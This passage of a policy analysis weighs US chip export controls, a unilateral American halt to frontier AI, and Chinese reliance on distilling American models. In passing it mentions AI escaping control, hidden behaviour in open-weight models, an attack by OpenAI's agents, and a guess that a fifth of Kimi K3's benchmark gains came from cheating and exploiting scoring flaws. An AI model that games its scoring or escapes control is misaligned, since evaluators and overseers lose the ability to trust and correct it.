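The table allows a test of Huang's argument. If he is entirely right that denial causes Chinese chipmaking to succeed and that sales would keep it weak, the relevant comparison is between strict enforcement with strong Chinese output and a transactional policy with weak output. The American advantage in 2030 is fivefold in both cases, but strict enforcement gives a larger advantage in 2027. If controls have only a small effect on Chinese output, strict enforcement is clearly better for the American position in 2030 as well.

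If China had strong chip production in 2030, that production would probably keep growing, and Washington would have lost its power to cut off supplies. Under the transactional policy, part of China's compute would sit in American clouds, and the US government could order companies to disconnect it. A five-fold compute advantage is worth more to the United States if China relies on American companies for some of its own compute. But Washington would have to be willing to disconnect Chinese customers in a crisis, before they had finished training the model it was worried about.

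The case for denial is therefore stronger if AI becomes decisive before about 2030, and the case for sales improves the longer it takes. Every number in the table is very uncertain, especially because of Chinese output, which makes more than a threefold difference in 2030 under strict enforcement. Rhodium Group expects a muddle between denial and sales, because of fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House.

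### What else the controls cost

The most visible cost is lost revenue. Nvidia's licensed sales of $2.4 billion in one quarter would come to almost $10 billion a year, and a 25% tariff on them would have brought the government about $600 million that quarter. For now the actual loss is smaller, because chips are scarce and American developers want all they can get. McGuire argues that the shortage makes sales to China especially hard to justify, since each chip sold there uses memory and manufacturing capacity that could serve an American buyer. Controls would cost Nvidia more if demand outside China fell.

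Other companies also bear costs. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists the expense of compliance and the risk of losing foreign customers permanently. It adds that allied governments have usually been less strict than Washington, which lets their companies make sales that American companies cannot. In Southeast Asia, data centre operators that had signed Chinese tenants are now reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

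Controls may also have strengthened China's open-weight models. Jin and colleagues counted forks of GitHub repositories around major American policy decisions. Forks are copies that developers make to change or build on someone else's code. Repositories linked to China gained an extra 0.143 forks a week on average, compared with 0.012 for those linked to the United States. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to compute. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also focused more on methods that save compute, such as compressing models.

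The increase is small in absolute terms, about one extra fork per repository every seven weeks. It is also only a correlation, so the controls may not have caused it. China promoted open-source software long before the controls, and its companies had other reasons to publish their models, such as winning users abroad. Still, developers who fear losing access to foreign technology would plausibly prefer models they can run and modify themselves. If controls do encourage this, they also reduce safety, because nobody can recall such models. The efficiency research is less of a threat to the American lead, since American companies can use any methods that Chinese researchers publish.

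Finally, export controls strain diplomacy with China. BIS filed the November rule days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and the commerce ministry warned of countermeasures (*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The threat is credible because in 2025 Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers around the world need for magnets and electronics. Controls also support the Chinese view that American talk of AI safety is a cover for containment, which makes an agreement to slow AI development harder to reach.

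Export controls could help Washington reach an agreement with Beijing if it offered to relax them in return for limits on Chinese AI development. Beijing would have to believe that the controls would end, and it has little reason to when American officials describe them as a way to keep China behind for good. Relaxing the controls would also give China the compute it would need if it later broke the agreement.

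### Controls after an American withdrawal

The United States could stop developing frontier AI and still deny China chips, because its legal authority to do so comes from American technology in the supply chain, not from American models. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes export controls as half of a strategy in which Washington restricts China's compute while expanding its own. Withdrawal would remove the second half. Controls could then still delay China, but they could no longer keep the United States ahead.

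Rhodium Group's ratios would then lose most of their meaning. A 17-fold advantage in compute does nothing for a country that has stopped training. What would matter is how long China needed to gather enough compute for a dangerous model. The scenarios give a rough idea of the delay. If American compute is the same under both policies, strict enforcement leaves China with about 58% as much compute in 2027 as the transactional policy would. In 2030 it leaves China with about 30% as much if Chinese output is weak, and 60% if it is strong. If China's compute doubles every year, the delays are:

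- nine months in 2027
- 21 months in 2030 with weak Chinese output
- nine months in 2030 with strong Chinese output

Better algorithms would shorten all of them.

The delay would end because a frontier project needs a certain amount of compute, regardless of its share of the world's total. The four million Huawei chips assumed for 2027 would equal only 2% of Nvidia's output. Even if each were 17 times weaker than Nvidia's best chip, together they would match about 235,000 of those chips, enough for a frontier training run. Huawei probably won't make four million, and Chinese companies would use many of them to serve customers, but an industry much smaller than Nvidia's can still be large enough to train a frontier model.

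Withdrawal could also weaken the export controls. American data centres would have spare capacity once frontier training stopped, and their owners would look for new customers. If the law ending American training left Chinese companies free to build or rent data centres in the United States, it could speed up China's AI progress. Congress would have to prevent that in the same law. Nvidia would lose much of its business at home and press harder for permission to sell abroad. With less revenue, it might also improve its chips more slowly, which would make it easier for Huawei to catch up.

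The allies' response is harder to predict. The Dutch and Japanese governments have given up sales of chipmaking equipment partly to help the United States stay ahead, and that reason would disappear if it withdrew. They might keep their restrictions if they shared the American fear of losing control of AI, but they would have less reason to if Washington had withdrawn because of an election result that the next election could reverse.

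## What is the case for American withdrawal, and what would it cost?

The people who come closest to advocating withdrawal defend an American halt as a first step towards a wider one, or as better than no halt at all. The strength of their arguments depends heavily on how long the halt would last and whether China could verify it.

### Who defends an American halt

In October 2024 PauseAI (2024) proposed a ban on training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It wrote that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now" and singled out the United States because nearly all the leading companies were there. But the group does not expect one country's halt to last without a treaty, a view it repeated in April (PauseAI, 2026).

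The executive director of PauseAI US, a related organisation, has gone further, though only as a personal view: "I also think unilateral pauses would make the world safer compared to no pauses." She argues that without American research to imitate, foreign developers would take longer to reach the same insights. She also thinks that every developer has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whatever the others do.

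Another proposal, from an online debate about AI strategy, is that the United States threaten "conventional escalation" if China refuses to slow down, "while being very transparent about not planning to develop AGI itself". Its author concedes that the idea has little political support now but thinks it could gain some as the danger becomes more obvious.

Other advocates expect each government to restrain its own companies out of self-interest. An AI that nobody can control would take power from the government along with everyone else, so they think leaders who understood the danger would stop their companies from building one, without waiting for the other country to do the same.

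Supporters of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill (S. 4214 in the Senate and H.R. 9442 in the House) present it as temporary. Progressive Secretary's campaign page, *Tell Congress to pass the “Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act”*, describes it as a pause on developing AI data centres while people find out whether they are safe.

Opponents of withdrawal have far more power than its supporters. According to Qi, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the country could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China. Many supporters of a mutual pause are just as opposed to a unilateral one. The pause supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* promises to criticise anyone who actually wants a unilateral pause as hard as opponents do.

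### Delaying the dangerous point

The simplest argument for withdrawal is that it removes the fastest developers. Suppose American companies are 12 months away from a dangerous level of AI and Chinese companies are five months behind them. An American halt would then delay that point from 12 months away to 17, even if China does not slow down. The delay would be longer if Chinese developers need American models to learn from.

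Five months is not much time for safety research. Amodei believes a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). An American halt would give them that much time only if it slowed China considerably.

Better algorithms also limit the delay. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calculates how long a developer with little compute would need to draw level with a leader that had stopped. The number of halvings is the base-2 logarithm of the leader's advantage:

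- with a tenth of the leader's compute: 3.3 halvings × 8 months = about 27 months
- with a hundredth: 6.6 halvings × 8 months = about 53 months

The estimate is uncertain. The first figure falls to 17 months if compute needs halve every five months, and rises to almost four years if they halve every 14 months. By the same method, the sixfold American advantage in compute that Rhodium Group expects for 2027 would equal a lead of about 21 months. That is probably too high, since Chinese models are only about five months behind despite their developers' shortage of chips.

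Critics reply that the extra months would come too early. Safety research is most valuable just before AI becomes able to escape control, when researchers can study systems similar to the dangerous ones. A country that is ahead at that point can stop and run tests. If the United States uses up its lead now, on weaker models, the two countries may reach the dangerous stage at the same time, and neither will dare to slow down. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* adds that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so they would lose the most ground.

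This is a strong objection to a temporary American pause but a weaker one to a permanent halt. If American companies left for good, China would have no close foreign rival, and Beijing could slow its own companies down with less risk of being overtaken. It might not do so, and those companies would still compete with one another. Supporters of withdrawal face an awkward choice, because a permanent halt would make the best use of the delay but would leave the technology to China.

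### Reassuring China

Goldstein and Salib warn in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that either country might start a war merely because it expected the other to leap ahead in AI. Arbel and Tokson call this a security dilemma, in which measures that one country considers defensive look like threats to the other. If the United States withdrew and China could verify it, China would have no American superintelligence to fear, no American training run to sabotage and less reason to hurry.

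Beijing would first have to believe that the United States had withdrawn. "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor," according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. A complete halt to development is easier to verify than a limit on its pace, because inspectors need to find only one large training run to prove a violation. But American data centres would still be running existing models, and that activity could conceal a secret project.

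Chinese observers are also quick to suspect other motives. In June Anthropic called on the leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. A law ending American training would be much harder to dismiss as marketing than a company's appeal.

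Even a halt that China believed in could shift the fear from Beijing to Washington. One supporter of a global moratorium imagines China six months ahead and Congress, expecting Chinese superintelligence at any moment, deciding that it would rather risk nuclear war than submit. The scenario is meant to help Americans understand how their own race looks from Beijing, but it also fairly describes how Washington might feel a year or two after withdrawing.

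Goldstein and Salib instead propose a joint US-China laboratory that would give both countries the most powerful AI at the same time. They compare AI development to a footrace in which the winner receives $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. Two runners who are level would be wise to cancel the race. But a runner who stops while the other keeps going still loses, so the example is an argument for a mutual agreement and against withdrawal.

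Defenders of withdrawal can answer that the United States would keep its nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even radically advanced AI could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to networks. If American weapons are equally safe, Washington would have less reason to panic about a Chinese lead. But Beijing would then also have less to fear from American AI today, so an American halt would do less to reassure it.

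### Refusing to build it

The moral argument does not depend on how China responds. Carlsmith lists several reasons for what he calls "dropping out of the race". One is that a developer may find it unacceptable to destroy humanity "even if someone else is going to do it anyways". Another is that a developer may want to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow.

In 1973 the moral philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job developing them. If he turns it down, a more enthusiastic researcher will take it and probably make faster progress. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Williams thought that people also have a special responsibility for what they themselves do.

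The strength of the argument depends partly on how dangerous superintelligence is. PauseAI's *FAQ* reports that AI safety researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome at 30% on average, with estimates from 2% to 97%. Among AI researchers in general, the mean was 14% and the median 5%. Most of these estimates imply that disaster is unlikely, but no regulator would approve an airliner with a 5% chance of crashing, and superintelligence would endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

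Unlike George, a government has a duty to protect its citizens. Carlsmith gives an example in which superintelligence carries a 50% risk of extinction if one's own country builds it first and 60% if the rival does. If the rival is certain to go ahead, a government that refuses to build takes no part in creating the danger, but it leaves its citizens at greater risk than if it had built first.

Defenders of withdrawal can question whether building first would make anyone safer. Carlsmith acknowledges that two projects may be more dangerous than one, because one country could lose control of its AI even if the other did not. If so, the American project adds to the danger, and refusing to build it protects people. Otherwise, defenders have to say that building superintelligence is wrong even when it would save lives. That position is coherent, but a democratic government would find it hard to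 impose on citizens who disagree.

The moral argument also rules out some milder forms of withdrawal. A company that trained dangerous models but kept them off the market would still be endangering people. Running existing models and denying China chips would both be acceptable.

### Gaining credibility for a treaty

A government that is speeding up its own AI development has trouble persuading others to stop. Carlsmith thinks AI development may resemble a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In his example, the risk of extinction falls to 10% if neither country rushes. The outcome of such a game depends on what each player expects, so credible restraint by one side can make restraint by the other more likely. Stopping first would be the clearest signal Washington could send. It would also counter the suspicion that American concern about safety is a cover for containing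 China.

Withdrawal, however, would give away much of what the United States has to trade. China would want a treaty partly to end American development, and if that had already ended, the United States could offer only a promise not to resume it. One critic compares a unilateral pause to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons and then facing extortion from Russia and China. The critic has no objection to smaller unilateral cuts as a gesture of good faith, because they leave a deterrent in place. With a five-month lead in AI, the United States could give up little as a similar gesture.

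A halt with an end date partly avoids this problem. The United States could stop training for three months and announce that it would resume unless China had agreed to inspections. It would lose perhaps three months of its five-month lead, but it would keep its chips, researchers and export controls, and the threat to resume would give Beijing a reason to negotiate. But companies would be tempted to use the three months to prepare their next training run, which would make the gesture less convincing.

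Credibility is a reasonable argument for a short, conditional halt but a poor one for permanent withdrawal, because the longer the United States stayed out, the less China would gain by signing an agreement.

### Letting someone else go first

Being first with a new technology can be a disadvantage. The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. After several Comets broke up in the air, investigators traced the problem to metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin. Boeing's 707 came later, benefited from those findings, and took most of the market. The United States could likewise let China discover which kinds of advanced AI are safe and then copy those kinds.

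Arbel and Tokson do not recommend withdrawal, but some of their evidence supports the case for it. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. AI products also do not become much more useful as more people use them, so customers can easily switch to a newcomer. By contrast, Arbel and Tokson point out that leaders in advanced lithography and stealth aircraft have stayed ahead for decades because the knowledge lies in factories and the skills of experienced staff. Frontier AI could become more like those industries if progress came to depend mainly on chips and electricity.

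The comparison with airliners fails because a Comet that broke up killed the people on board, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger everyone, wherever it began. Americans would face much the same danger from a Chinese accident as from one at home, but with less warning and no influence over the design. If the Chinese project succeeded, China might be powerful enough to keep latecomers out. The United States would gain from waiting only if China had failures serious enough to learn from but small enough to survive.

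Developers everywhere can learn from failures such as the attack by OpenAI's agents without having built those agents. Waiting also makes sense where the harm mostly stays in one country, for example if hospitals come to depend on unreliable AI or companies replace workers too quickly. These are good reasons to be cautious about adopting AI, but they do not justify leaving the development of superintelligence to someone else.

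### Investment and revenue

Stanford counts $285.9 billion of American private AI investment, a little under 1% of an economy of about $30 trillion. Some of the money goes to companies that do not build frontier models, and the count leaves out much of what large companies spend on their own data centres.

The effect on growth would depend heavily on what the law banned. In *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession*, the conservative outlet Townhall reports that Sanders has conceded his data centre bill could cause a recession and blames the technology companies for ignoring the consequences (Bolt, 2026). A construction ban would quickly reduce orders for builders, electrical suppliers and chipmakers. A ban on frontier training alone would let companies finish data centres for existing models, though they would need fewer.

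Companies could keep selling those models, and their revenue might hold up until Chinese models caught up, perhaps in five months at China's current pace. Revenue would then start to fall as many customers switched to whatever was better or cheaper. Share prices would fall much sooner, since investors have paid for future growth. Anthropic went public on 19 November, so ordinary shareholders would now lose money too.

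A Commerce Department order in June 2026 showed, on a small scale, what a sudden halt might look like. The department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order included the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by shutting off its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Its other models kept running. By the end of the month the department had authorised release to certain trusted partners.

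The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers", according to LBC (2026). The episode shows that Washington can take a frontier model off the market within a day. But the order restricted customers' access without stopping training, so development could continue. A law designed for safety would instead stop training and let customers keep using existing models.

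Withdrawal could also delay medical and scientific advances. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom concludes that even a perfectly run global pause should generally last no more than a few years, because safe superintelligence might prevent many of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Carlsmith, who gives more weight to future generations, estimates that a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and one percentage point. An American halt would delay the benefits by less than a global one, because China might still provide them, but it would also reduce the danger by less.

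### Defence

The clearest near-term military loss would be in hacking, where the best American models were far ahead of Kimi K3 in July's tests. If the United States withdrew, its models would stay at roughly their current level and Chinese models would probably pass them. American defenders could still use the old models to fix many flaws, and they know their own systems better than an attacker does. They would be most exposed to flaws that only a newer model could find.

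They could download Chinese open-weight models to help. But the American government would be reluctant to use these on classified networks, since nobody can yet examine a model thoroughly enough to rule out hidden behaviour.

Congress could reduce the loss by exempting military projects, but this would undo most of the reassurance to China, because Beijing has most reason to fear a secret military programme. It would also leave the most dangerous work to people who face little outside scrutiny. A narrower exemption for using existing models to find and repair software flaws would damage Chinese trust much less.

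### Safety research

Much of the research on controlling advanced AI takes place inside the American companies that build it. Carlsmith notes that a developer can drop out of the race and continue this research, probably with more resources, and share the results with everyone. For the research to help control Chinese AI, Chinese developers would have to use it. They would have a commercial reason to adopt methods that made their products more reliable, but not methods that only slowed them down.

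American researchers would also lose access to new American frontier models. They could still do a good deal of useful work with existing American models and the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. But they would not see how the Chinese companies had trained these models, and they could not test them before release. If a company never released a dangerous model, they might not know that it existed.

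A capability ceiling set just below the level at which models can carry out AI research would also give up some of the most promising safety tools. Carlsmith hopes that AI will do much of the work of making later systems safe, because human researchers are too few and too slow. A model that can do this can probably also help build more capable AI. Congress could allow such models for supervised safety research, but China would then have to trust the supervisors.

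### Moving abroad and starting again

Some companies would try to move to countries that still allowed frontier development. Washington could make this difficult, because a frontier developer needs huge numbers of advanced chips and American export rules already cover many of the places it might go. The June order suggests that the government could also stop a company from sending its existing models abroad.

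Researchers are much harder to keep. They would take their knowledge of methods with them, and those who grew up in China might take jobs there. If whole teams moved to an allied country with enough chips, frontier development would continue under another government. To prevent this, the United States would need its allies to pass similar laws, so even a unilateral withdrawal would depend partly on diplomacy.

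Starting again would be slow. If the United States stopped for a year and needed another six months to rebuild, while China kept its present pace, it would end up about 13 months behind:

12 months + 6 months − 5-month lead = 13 months

The six-month figure is only a guess. Companies would have to hire new staff, replace ageing chips and relearn techniques that nobody had written down. Restarting an industry can take decades. The plant near Denver that made plutonium cores for nuclear warheads stopped production in 1989, and 35 years later the United States had still not restored large-scale production. AI should be much easier to restart, since chips would remain on sale and American companies could learn from published Chinese models.

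Restarting after a halt would also be dangerous, because chips and algorithms would have improved in the meantime and the first new models might be far stronger than the last old ones. Astral Codex Ten notes that gradual progress seems safer, because developers can find and fix faults in relatively simple systems first. A country that had fallen behind would be tempted to skip its tests.

### Which costs come with which form of withdrawal

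Few of these costs apply equally to every way of stopping.

| | End all frontier training | Capability ceiling | Withhold new models from the market | Stop first, resume if China does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and investment | Very large loss | Small until models near the ceiling, then large | Large loss | Small if the halt is short |
| Defence | Large loss, growing with time | Large loss once China passes the ceiling | Small loss | Small if the halt is short |
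| Safety research | No new American models to study | No models above the ceiling | Small loss inside companies, larger outside | Small loss |
| Bargaining power | Mostly gone, except for control of chips | Partly kept | Mostly kept | Kept if the threat to resume is credible |
| Staff and firms leaving | Very likely | Likely near the ceiling | Less likely | Unlikely if companies keep paying |
| Difficulty of restarting | High | Moderate | Low | Low to moderate |

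Withholding new models gives up little in defence or bargaining power but leaves the main danger in place. Ending all training gives up the most in nearly every row. A ceiling postpones much of the loss until models approach it, and by then the government should know more about how dangerous they are. A ceiling is therefore easier to justify than an immediate end to training, if anyone can measure where the ceiling is.

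The conditional halt has the smallest downside of the options that interrupt development. Most of that downside grows with the length of the halt, so it would stay small only if the president restarted development when China refused. The president would be strongly tempted to extend the deadline, especially if talks seemed to be going well.

### Earlier cases of unilateral restraint

In November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons. He limited American work to defensive research, and the military destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, and Western governments learned the scale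 of the programme only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. Some of the programme's scientists believed that the Americans were cheating too.

Soviet deception about biological weapons did the United States little strategic harm, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. Biological weapons were also difficult to use and earned no money. Frontier AI, by contrast, has large commercial and military uses, and the United States has no obvious substitute for it. When anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, it killed at least 66 people, all in the Soviet Union. An AI accident abroad might not be contained in the same way, because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, while an AI that escaped control could cross borders in seconds.

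Mikhail Gorbachev tried a conditional halt to nuclear testing in August 1985. He stopped Soviet tests, invited the United States to do the same and let American scientists install seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. The 18-month pause did the Soviet Union little harm because it still had its whole arsenal. An AI halt of that length would be more than three times as long as the current American lead. Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991, and this time the United States followed within a year.

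Unilateral restraint worked quickly in the autumn of 1991. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar cuts, without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and both governments were afraid that someone might lose control of the weapons. A shared fear of losing control of AI could have a similar effect. But in 1991 both countries kept thousands of other warheads, so neither relied on the other's good faith for its security.

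The United States has also dropped out of a technological race and done well. In 1971 Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, while Britain, France and the Soviet Union continued with theirs. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, the Soviet aircraft carried passengers for about seven months, and Boeing prospered with slower planes. The United States lost little by withdrawing because supersonic airliners turned out to have little commercial value. The same could be true of some AI products, but the people most worried about superintelligence want to stop it because they expect it to be extremely powerful, which is also why others want to build it first.

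## Would China slow down if the United States stopped?

China would probably slow down, though nobody has measured by how much. Chinese developers train their models partly on the answers of American ones, and they save time by using methods that American companies have already shown to work. But they also invent their own methods. American models now lead by about five months, so if they stopped improving, Chinese models would pass them in about ten months even if they improved only half as fast as they do now.

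tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own compute, researchers and data. The American-derived part comes from distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, researchers who return from the United States and the use of American models as assistants. After an American halt, China's pace would depend increasingly on how fast the homegrown part could grow by itself.

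### Distillation

To distil an American model, a Chinese team sends it many difficult questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The team can also have the American model grade the Chinese model's work. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to use one expensive query repeatedly, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model.

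Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect about 45 million exchanges with Claude. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, attributes 28.8 million of them to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's own counts, and no outsider has verified them.

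Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges would contain 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One of Olmo 3's main post-training datasets has 20 billion. The MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges are enough to improve a model noticeably, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much.

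Lambert still doubts that distillation is crucial, because the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and software rewards its successes. The model must make these attempts itself, so a developer cannot copy them from Claude, and generating them uses most of the compute.

The best general estimate of the benefit of distillation comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Small models trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 needed several times less compute to reach a given score on a science test, and at least a hundred times less on a mathematics test. Across a wider range of skills, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, which would not make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

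The eight-month halving time that Carlsmith uses for compute needs gives a rough conversion into months. If distillation cuts those needs to a third, then:

1.6 halvings × 8 months = about 13 months

This estimate is probably too high, since the same method also makes the American lead look much longer than it is. The DeepSeek researchers guess that the gap would be nine months without distillation, rather than three to six, which implies that distillation shortens it by three to six months.

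### DeepSeek and Kimi K3

Around the release of R1, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. Arbel and Tokson recount that DeepSeek's V3 also repeatedly called itself ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3 identified itself to one tester as Claude about one time in ten. These incidents suggest that American models' outputs got into the training data, but they don't show how much the outputs helped. Some of those outputs could have come from chatbot text people had posted online.

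In September OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning, which users do not normally see. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company gave no hard evidence. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the campaign can have contributed little to that model, but it could have helped Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed in October.

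Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, made a rough guess at why Kimi K3 had gained so much on benchmarks, which Mowshowitz reproduces:

| Source of Kimi K3's outsized benchmark gains | Share |
|---|---|
| Training aimed at benchmarks | 25% |
| Training aimed at common uses, and shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating and exploiting flaws in the scoring | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
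| Innovations that Western frontier models did not already have | 10% |
| Real gains on unfamiliar kinds of problem | 10% |

Only three of the 15 percentage points that Leech attributes to distillation come from imitating Claude's answers, and the other 12 come from using frontier models to grade or select training material. Leech was explaining why the scores were surprisingly high, not where all of Kimi K3's ability came from, so his figures do not mean the model would have been 85% as good without Claude.

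An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed.

The history of the gap doesn't clearly support either side. By SCSP's approximate figures, the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fell from 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, over a year before Anthropic publicly accused any of the four companies. It grew to nine points by November 2025, then fell to about five by July 2026, after the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has reported. Distillation may have helped narrow the gap this second time, but the dates alone cannot prove it.

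### Other ways American work helps China

**Proof that a method works** helps followers avoid using compute on dead ends. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1, released four months after OpenAI's o1, took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative. Followers still need to experiment, and MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

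Published research also shows how a result was achieved. Nobody has quantified its value to China, but a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. American companies also read Chinese papers, so publication helps both sides.

**Open-weight releases** once helped China more than they do now. DeepSeek built some small versions of R1 on Meta's Llama, but the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, and some American developers use them. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot confirmed in a post quoted by Willison. Thinking Machines used training data generated by the same model, according to the venture capital firm Sequoia. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that developers can use open-weight models as teachers instead of Claude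 or GPT. Chinese companies could therefore replace some of the American outputs they lost, but a Chinese teacher would help them less in catching up with a stronger American model.

Staff who change companies can take methods with them. This probably helps China only modestly now, because most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

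Theft could transfer a whole model at once. Arbel and Tokson mention at least one known theft of proprietary data from a major AI company, and others may have gone unnoticed. How much theft has contributed to Chinese models is unknown, since successful spies would have good reason to keep it secret.

An American halt would affect these channels differently:

| Channel | After an American halt |
|---|---|
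| Distillation | Continues while the last American models remain on sale |
| Published research | Old papers remain, but few new ones on frontier training appear |
| Open-weight models | Little change |
| Hired staff | Could increase if American researchers lose their jobs |
| Theft | Existing models and unpublished methods remain worth stealing |
| Proof that a method works | Ends for new methods |

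Much of the help would therefore continue while China was catching up. Chinese developers would miss it most once they reached the level where American developers had stopped, because they would then have to work out for themselves what to try next.

### Can Chinese developers lead?

Chinese companies have already contributed important methods. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record a model keeps of the text it has read. It also developed group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question instead of training a second model to judge them. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques. Several Chinese techniques have since become central to the design of American models, according to *America First*, an essay from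 the newsletter mtslive. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the leading American companies reveal little about their designs.

Kimi K3 uses another such method, Kimi Delta Attention. Standard attention compares each new word with every earlier one, which takes more computation as the text grows. Kimi Delta Attention instead keeps a compact memory, replacing outdated entries and letting different parts fade at different rates. SemiAnalysis describes it as an adaptation of an earlier method, DeltaNet, with fast software that Moonshot wrote itself.

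Moonshot says its new designs and better training data make Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient with compute as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. If so, the compute it needs for the same performance is halving about every nine months, almost as fast as the estimated eight months for the field as a whole. But American models may have helped produce the better data, and Leech thought Western frontier models already had equivalents of most of the new methods.

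Finding a new direction may be harder than improving an existing one. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which have far more compute than their Chinese rivals, developed modern language models, scaling laws (rules for predicting how performance improves with size) and reasoning models. Developers need a lot of compute to test whether an idea works at large scale. Mowshowitz believes Beijing has deliberately chosen to follow, and that taking the lead would be difficult, expensive and slow even if the United States fully paused.

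Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a permanent end to distillation would be a temporary setback, mostly for independent developers, since larger companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own. Both views could be right. Data from Chinese apps and devices might replace Claude's answers, but it would not help developers choose which new method to pursue.

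### "America First"

The essay *America First* appeared in the summer of 2026, soon after Kimi K3 and the employees' letter on pacing. It points out that some people claim both that the United States cannot slow down because China would overtake it and that Chinese models advance by copying public American ones. These claims are in tension because, if Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American models might slow the whole world without a treaty.

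The essay suggests that American companies could preserve their lead by releasing new capabilities more slowly while continuing to make progress in private. It acknowledges that all this is speculation and not "particularly empirically grounded". It relies on Leech's breakdown without establishing how confident he was in it. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from the public capabilities of American ones.

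That would be useful to know, but both claims can be true. A company that copies because copying is cheap may still be able to do original work when there is nothing left to copy. Leech's 15% figure also only weakly supports the idea that Chinese progress as a whole depends on American models.

The argument works better for pacing than for withdrawal. If American models kept improving slowly, a follower that depends on them could remain behind indefinitely. If they stopped improving, even a slow follower would eventually catch up unless it also stopped almost completely.

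### A partial test

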